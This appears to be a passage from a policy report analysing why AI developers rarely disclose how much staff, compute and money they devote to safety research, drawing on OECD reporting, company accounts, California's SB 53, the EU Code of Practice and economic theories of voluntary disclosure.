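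Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reviewed the first round and found that the scheme's flexibility let many kinds of organization take part but made their reports harder to compare. In the 2025 answers on research, for example, OpenAI described its programs, Google counted papers and Anthropic gave references, so no two of the three can be compared directly.

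The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, with simpler questions that depend on whether an organization develops AI models, builds applications or uses them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had promised to complete it. On October 2, 2026, it published 31 reports, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral had promised to report but was not on the list as of late November. No Chinese developer has taken part in either round.

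Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents now choose many of their answers from set options, which should make reports easier to compare. But a ticked box, like a yes in Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, can confirm only that a company does something. Showing whether a company had increased its effort from one report to the next would require a question about amounts.

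### What financial accounts show

Publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts, which are far more reliable than answers to a voluntary survey. These accounts show a company's total research spending and what the money buys, such as staff time or computing power, but rarely what the research is for.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies. Two of them, the Chinese rivals Z.ai and MiniMax, listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed financial documents. The third, Anthropic, was still private when Epoch estimated its spending, and that estimate relies on reporting by The Information.

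| Category | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | Included in "other" | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | $2.9 billion (30%) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
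| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is less certain than the others. The Information reported projected revenue of $4.5 billion, a projected loss of $5.2 billion, training costs of $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. From these figures, Epoch worked out the rest:

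total expenses = $4.5 billion + $5.2 billion = $9.7 billion

cost of serving customers = $4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

staff and other = $9.7 billion − $4.1 billion − $2.7 billion = $2.9 billion

Epoch calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative", partly because secondhand reports don't make clear which accounting methods a company used. The loss also excludes depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out, so the true total may be higher.

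None of the four categories is safety, and safety spending could fall under all of them, so it can't be separated from other spending using these categories. A company pays an alignment researcher's salary out of its staff budget, and the researcher's experiments use research compute. Monitoring a deployed model may count as a cost of serving customers, and a grant to a university would probably come under "other".

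The accounts would become much more useful if a company also published safety's share. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research compute for one week in July 2026. If the share had been the same throughout 2025, the company would have spent about $246 million on compute for safety that year:

0.06 × $4.1 billion = $246 million

This calculation is only an illustration, because it leaves out salaries and the 6% comes from a single week in a different year. But it shows that the share is the missing figure, since the total can come from journalists or the company's own accounts.

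Companies' financial statements don't show what share of research spending goes to safety because accounting standards don't require companies to break down that spending by purpose. American standards require a company to disclose the total research and development cost it charged as an expense each year, and international standards have a similar requirement. A company that spent $10 billion on research would report the same total whether $10 million or $1 billion of it went to safety.

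Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta each report one total for research and development and break down their results by business, such as Google's cloud division or Meta's Reality Labs, which makes virtual reality headsets. Safety research is not a separate business, so it has no line in either company's accounts, and investors can't tell from them whether spending on it is rising.

For financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, American companies will have to split major expense lines into components such as employee pay and depreciation. Alphabet's accounts for 2027 should therefore show how much of its research expense went on pay. These components are also grouped by type of expense, so the figure will combine safety researchers' salaries with those of everyone else in research.

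American securities rules also require a listed company to describe its workforce, including the total number of employees if that is material to investors. They don't require a count of safety staff, though a company is free to add a safety figure. The same rules apply to a registration statement, which a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one in 2026. A safety figure in a registration statement would deserve more trust than one in a blog post, because investors can sue over material misstatements in the filing.

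### Duties to provide resources and duties to publish them

A law that requires a company to devote adequate resources to safety may increase effort without letting outsiders see it. If the law instead requires the company to publish what it devotes, it could reveal that effort is low without obliging the company to raise it. The main AI laws and codes contain a few requirements to devote adequate resources and almost none to disclose them.

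| Rule or code | Duty to provide safety resources | Duty to publish their amount |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for managing severe risks | No |
| Seoul commitments | Yes, "sufficient resources" | No |
| American securities rules | No | Only total research cost and total staff |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule about effort. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that build the most capable models promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including the staff, money and compute that outsiders have been trying to estimate.

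The EU's wording is a limited test of research pledges. It covers the management of risks from a company's own models, so a company could comply by funding evaluators and security staff while doing little exploratory research. The word "appropriate", like "sufficient" in the Seoul text, also doesn't specify an amount. Signatories may have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but they can remove sensitive commercial information and don't have to state their budgets. The European Commission can request information from companies under the AI Act, so a regulator might learn a figure that the public never sees. Meta declined to sign the code.

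California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new advanced model. The law specifies many topics for the framework, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and internal governance, but not safety staffing, budgets or compute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law, and it doesn't require disclosure of those three either.

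OpenAI has a further duty that applies to no other developer, under agreements it made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized the restructuring, the agreements require OpenAI's for-profit company to publish annual reports on its progress toward its mission. A safety headcount would fit naturally in these reports, but OpenAI could arguably describe its progress at length without saying how many people or chips were involved. The campaign also argues that much of the information needed to judge OpenAI's compliance with the agreements is not public.

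Among voluntary schemes, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to asking for the missing numbers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score how much AI companies disclose about their main models. Its indicators include how a company divides compute among the teams that build a model and how it organizes the employees involved. A complete answer could reveal how much of the compute and staff goes to safety. But it would cover only the work on one model and could leave out longer-term research that doesn't contribute to a particular product. Companies that don't answer lose points but face no other penalty.

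SB 53 could still give a voluntary figure some legal force. A large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, and if it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company's framework committed at least 10% of its research compute to safety, the company could later lower the figure to 5%, but it would have to do so publicly and give a reason. If it kept the 10% in the framework and used less, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but a company that makes the same promise only in a blog post faces no such penalty.

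## Why companies rarely publish the figures

A company that gives an unusually large share of its resources to safety research seems to have good reason to advertise it. Economic theory predicts that, under certain conditions, even companies with low figures end up revealing them. Few AI developers have published theirs, and the ways the theory can fail suggest several possible explanations.

### Why silence should not last

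Economic theory predicts that a seller will always disclose the quality of its product if it knows that quality and can prove it at no cost, because buyers assume the worst of a seller that stays silent. Economists call this prediction unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

Suppose four firms give 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of their research compute to safety. Observers know the figures but not which firm each belongs to, so they assign every firm that doesn't publish its figure the average of the unpublished figures.

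| Step | Shares of the silent firms | Share observers assign to each | Firms that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% | 4.75% | 5% and 10% |
| 2 | 1%, 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | None |

The last firm never publishes anything, but observers learn its figure anyway because it is the only one left.

The assumptions Dranove and Jin list behind this result include that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality completely, and that quality has a single, well-defined dimension. Buyers must also know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI safety research.

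In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety accounted for 6% of its research compute. This could have led other companies to publish their own figures, since a rival with a higher share would have had a reason to disclose it. No rival is known to have done so by early December, although less than three months is a short time for a company to decide.

### Disclosure costs and competitors

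Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, such as the expense of an audit or the value of the information to competitors. A firm then publishes only if its figure exceeds the one observers would otherwise assign to it by more than the cost. In the example, suppose publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 2.5 percentage points. If only the 10% firm publishes, observers assign the other three their average of 3%:

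10% firm: 10 − 3 = 7 points gained, more than the cost

5% firm: 5 − 3 = 2 points gained, less than the cost

The 5% firm therefore stays silent, and so do the two below it. But more disclosure is also possible at the same cost. If observers expect the 5% firm to publish, they assign 2% to any silent firm, and the 5% firm now gains 3 points by publishing. Both outcomes are stable, so observers' expectations can determine how much firms reveal.

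Firms have little reason to encourage such an expectation, so pressure for more disclosure would have to come from outside. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that when a model of this kind has two stable outcomes, no firm is worse off in the one with less disclosure. With less disclosure here, the 1% and 3% firms are assumed to be at 3% instead of 2%, the 5% firm gets 3 points instead of 2.5 after costs, and the 10% firm is unaffected.

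Anthropic has given the clearest statement that disclosure could help competitors. It gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It gave this reason for withholding evidence about research speed, not safety budgets. Z.ai said in 2025 that its safety staff numbers were confidential. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving staff numbers or a reason for leaving them out.

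How a safety figure might help a rival is therefore largely a matter of inference. Headcounts for each team could show which research directions a company is betting on. A company that published both the level and the share of its safety compute would also reveal its total:

30,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 0.03 = 1 million H100-equivalents

A company could avoid revealing its total computing power by publishing only the share that goes to safety. OpenAI has already disclosed the electrical power its computing fleet uses, so its total is largely known. Competition is a good explanation for withholding detailed breakdowns but a weaker one for withholding a single rounded percentage. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk even though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind them. An outside auditor could confirm a safety share on similar terms.

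Revealing a high safety share could still hurt a company. Smith notes that a firm has more reason to hide good news if it is also good news for competitors. If a company announced that a third of its research compute went to safety, people worried about AI risk would be pleased, but rivals would learn that the company had fewer chips for building more capable models.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a related problem. An AI lab that finds a dangerous capability can warn the public, which helps others defend themselves. But the warning also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress, and the rival may speed up its own research. Suppose a warning is worth 2 units to a lab, and half of all warnings cause the rival to speed up. This costs an advanced lab 2 units and a less advanced lab 1. The expected value of warning is:

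advanced lab: 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1

less advanced lab: 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

In Ding's model, a lab issues a warning only if it gains more from doing so than it spends on preparing the report. The lab with the most valuable lead gains the least, so it is the most likely to withhold what it has found. Nobody has shown that companies decide whether to publish their safety budgets in the same way, but if they did, observers who took silence as a sign of low spending would sometimes misjudge the best companies.

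Confidential reporting would help test whether competition is the main obstacle. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers disclose information about their models to governments but not to competitors. It also proposes sharing some potentially damaging information with other developers and experts without naming the company. A company that withholds its safety share only because of competitors should be willing to give it to a regulator on these terms, so a refusal would probably mean the company had another reason.

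### Whether companies know their own figures

A company may not publish a figure because it has never calculated one. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when competitors could not use it. In the theory that became standard, managers can withhold bad news because investors can't tell them from managers who have no news.

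Suppose there are eight firms. Four have measured their safety shares and found 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and the other four have the same shares but haven't measured them. Publishing is free, but a firm can't prove that it lacks a figure. If the measured firms with 5% and 10% publish, six firms remain silent:

(1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 10) ÷ 6 = 3.8%

The firm that measured 3% would now look worse if it published its figure than if it stayed silent, so it doesn't publish, and neither does the 1% firm. Unraveling stops halfway because outsiders can't tell firms with low figures from firms that have none.

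This explanation is more plausible for the total share of a company's resources that goes to safety than for the resources of a single team. OpenAI reportedly reviewed the Superalignment team's compute budget every quarter, so someone there must have known roughly what the team received. Adding up the safety work of every team is harder, because one training run can serve several purposes. But Anthropic produced an estimate, and a company with OpenAI's resources could surely do the same. If OpenAI doesn't have the figure, it has probably chosen not to calculate it.

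Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information. This applies to safety headcount, at least for dedicated teams, because a company pays the members of those teams every month.

### Figures that outsiders cannot check or compare

Unraveling also requires that firms be able to prove their claims. The results in Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. Without verification, a firm with a 1% share could claim 10%, so observers would discount every claim, and a firm that truthfully reported 10% would gain less by publishing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments and that others be able to verify these disclosures.

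Safety research has no agreed definition, which causes a similar problem even if everyone is honest. A company that leaves out dual-purpose research looks less committed than one that does the same work but counts it, so companies have a reason to either count it or publish nothing. A company that changes its definition can also appear to have cut its effort, as may have happened with Z.ai's two staffing answers.

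Companies can still publish a figure despite these problems, though the problems make it less useful. Anthropic released its 6% before any outsider had verified it. Giving both a strict and a generous figure would deal with much of the boundary problem. The lack of a standard therefore better explains why published figures are hard to compare than why companies publish nothing at all.

### Exposure once a number is public

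OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute gave journalists and senators something specific to ask about. A promise only to prioritize safety would have been much harder to challenge. Other developers may have concluded that a number brings more trouble than credit, though this is an inference, since none of them gave that reason when asked about staff.

A company that publishes one figure will also be expected to publish more. Dranove and Jin describe a theory in which a seller with a high score stays silent because it fears having to disclose a lower one later. Suppose a company's safety share varies between 4% and 8% from quarter to quarter, depending on when it trains large models. If it first publishes an 8% quarter, the next figure will probably be lower, and could be half as large without any change in policy. Publishing annual averages would reduce this risk.

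The law gives companies a stronger reason to avoid promising a figure than to avoid reporting one. California's SB 53 could make a promised share enforceable, while an estimate of last year's share doesn't commit the company to anything. A misleading estimate could still cause legal trouble, especially in a securities filing. Anthropic's figure carried little legal risk because it described a single past week and came with caveats.

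### Weak demand

A company gains little from publishing its figures if nobody rewards it for doing so. Customers who buy a coding assistant may care whether it leaks their data, but research on controlling much more capable systems is unlikely to improve the product they buy. We found no customer survey that tests this, so it remains an assumption.

Investors may even dislike a high share. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) is about firms that are unsure what their audience prefers. In the four-firm example, the 10% firm publishes first because every observer prefers a higher share. If half the audience thought 10% was too high, that firm would no longer be sure to gain from publishing.

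Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay "real costs for safety" and wanted to sound like a normal company. That is one critic's reading, but a company trying to give this impression would have little reason to publish how many chips it keeps from profitable uses.

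Ratings give companies little reason to publish the figures either. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index specifically covers safety staffing or safety's share of compute. A company can leave its staff numbers out of the institute's survey and still get credit for its papers. Ratings that only score yes or no give companies even less reason to state an amount.

The public may also expect too much. Unraveling relies on observers knowing roughly what shares exist. If people assumed that the typical AI company gave 20% of its research compute to safety, even the 10% firm would look worse after publishing, and all four would stay silent. Anthropic's 6% looks small next to the one-third standard Geoffrey Hinton suggested. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was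 less harmful, because the information could reduce demand for all cigarettes.

Observers may also fail to treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) describe an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many of the other players were not skeptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. People who follow AI companies rarely get such feedback, because the true safety shares almost never become public.

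Silence can even be a sign of strength. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that among A-grade restaurants, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. They think some of the best restaurants stayed silent to show they had nothing to prove, which economists call countersignaling.

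The survey results on AI safety staff look somewhat similar, since only xAI and Z.ai gave numbers. But a small company with one or two safety teams may find its safety staff easier to count.

### What companies publish when they choose

Companies do publish detailed internal measures. To estimate how much of its research Claude led, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, IT之家 reported. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model graded the work on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

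A company that can grade how much AI contributed to each task, as Anthropic did, could probably also label those tasks as safety work, capability work or both. Tasks labelled "both" would make the safety share a range instead of a single figure, and the company would still have to weight each task by the staff time or compute it used. These difficulties seem no greater than the ones Anthropic accepted in its grading.

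In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which is evidence that companies will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. METR used the record to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's rivals could make the same calculation and would presumably find it more useful than a safety percentage.

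These measures also make the companies look technically impressive, which a modest safety share would not. Anthropic, however, said it released its own figures because the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development. Its *When AI Builds Itself* argues that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development requires direct evidence from inside AI companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. The same argument applies to measuring safety effort.

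Anthropic published its 6% safety share alongside the research figures, so at least one leading developer can estimate and release such a figure. Press coverage gave the company mixed encouragement to publish it again. Campbell (2026) (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) and IT之家 put Claude's role in their headlines, while EconoTimes led with the safety share.

Large developers could produce a rough figure, so difficulty is a poor explanation for their publishing nothing at all. They have more likely judged that publishing would bring too little benefit to justify the drawbacks and risks. The evidence doesn't show which drawback matters most, and the answer may differ between companies.

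### What silence allows an observer to infer

How much an observer can learn from silence depends on how often a company with a high share would publish it. Suppose half of all companies have high safety shares and half have low ones, and those with low shares never publish. The chance that a silent company has a low share is:

if 80% of high-share companies publish: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

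if 10% of high-share companies publish: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%

Silence is strong evidence of a low share in the first case, but in the second it barely changes the 50% chance the observer started with. The current situation looks more like the second, because almost no company publishes its figures and a company with a high share could have plausible reasons to stay silent. Google DeepMind's blank answers about staff are therefore weak evidence that it has few safety researchers.

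A company's decision not to publish a figure is more informative when it had an unusually good reason to publish. In 2024, senators asked OpenAI about its 20% pledge, but it gave them no current percentage. If it had been giving a fifth of all its compute to safety, it could have answered its critics by saying so, without much harm to its competitive position. The omission is some evidence that the share was lower, but it doesn't show how much lower, or whether OpenAI broke its pledge, which was narrower than a fifth of all its compute.

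A company that stops publishing a figure also reveals more than one that never started. If Anthropic released no further safety shares, observers would still know that it knew how to calculate them. One likely explanation would be that the share had fallen, though the company might also have changed its definition or decided that the first figure had helped its competitors.
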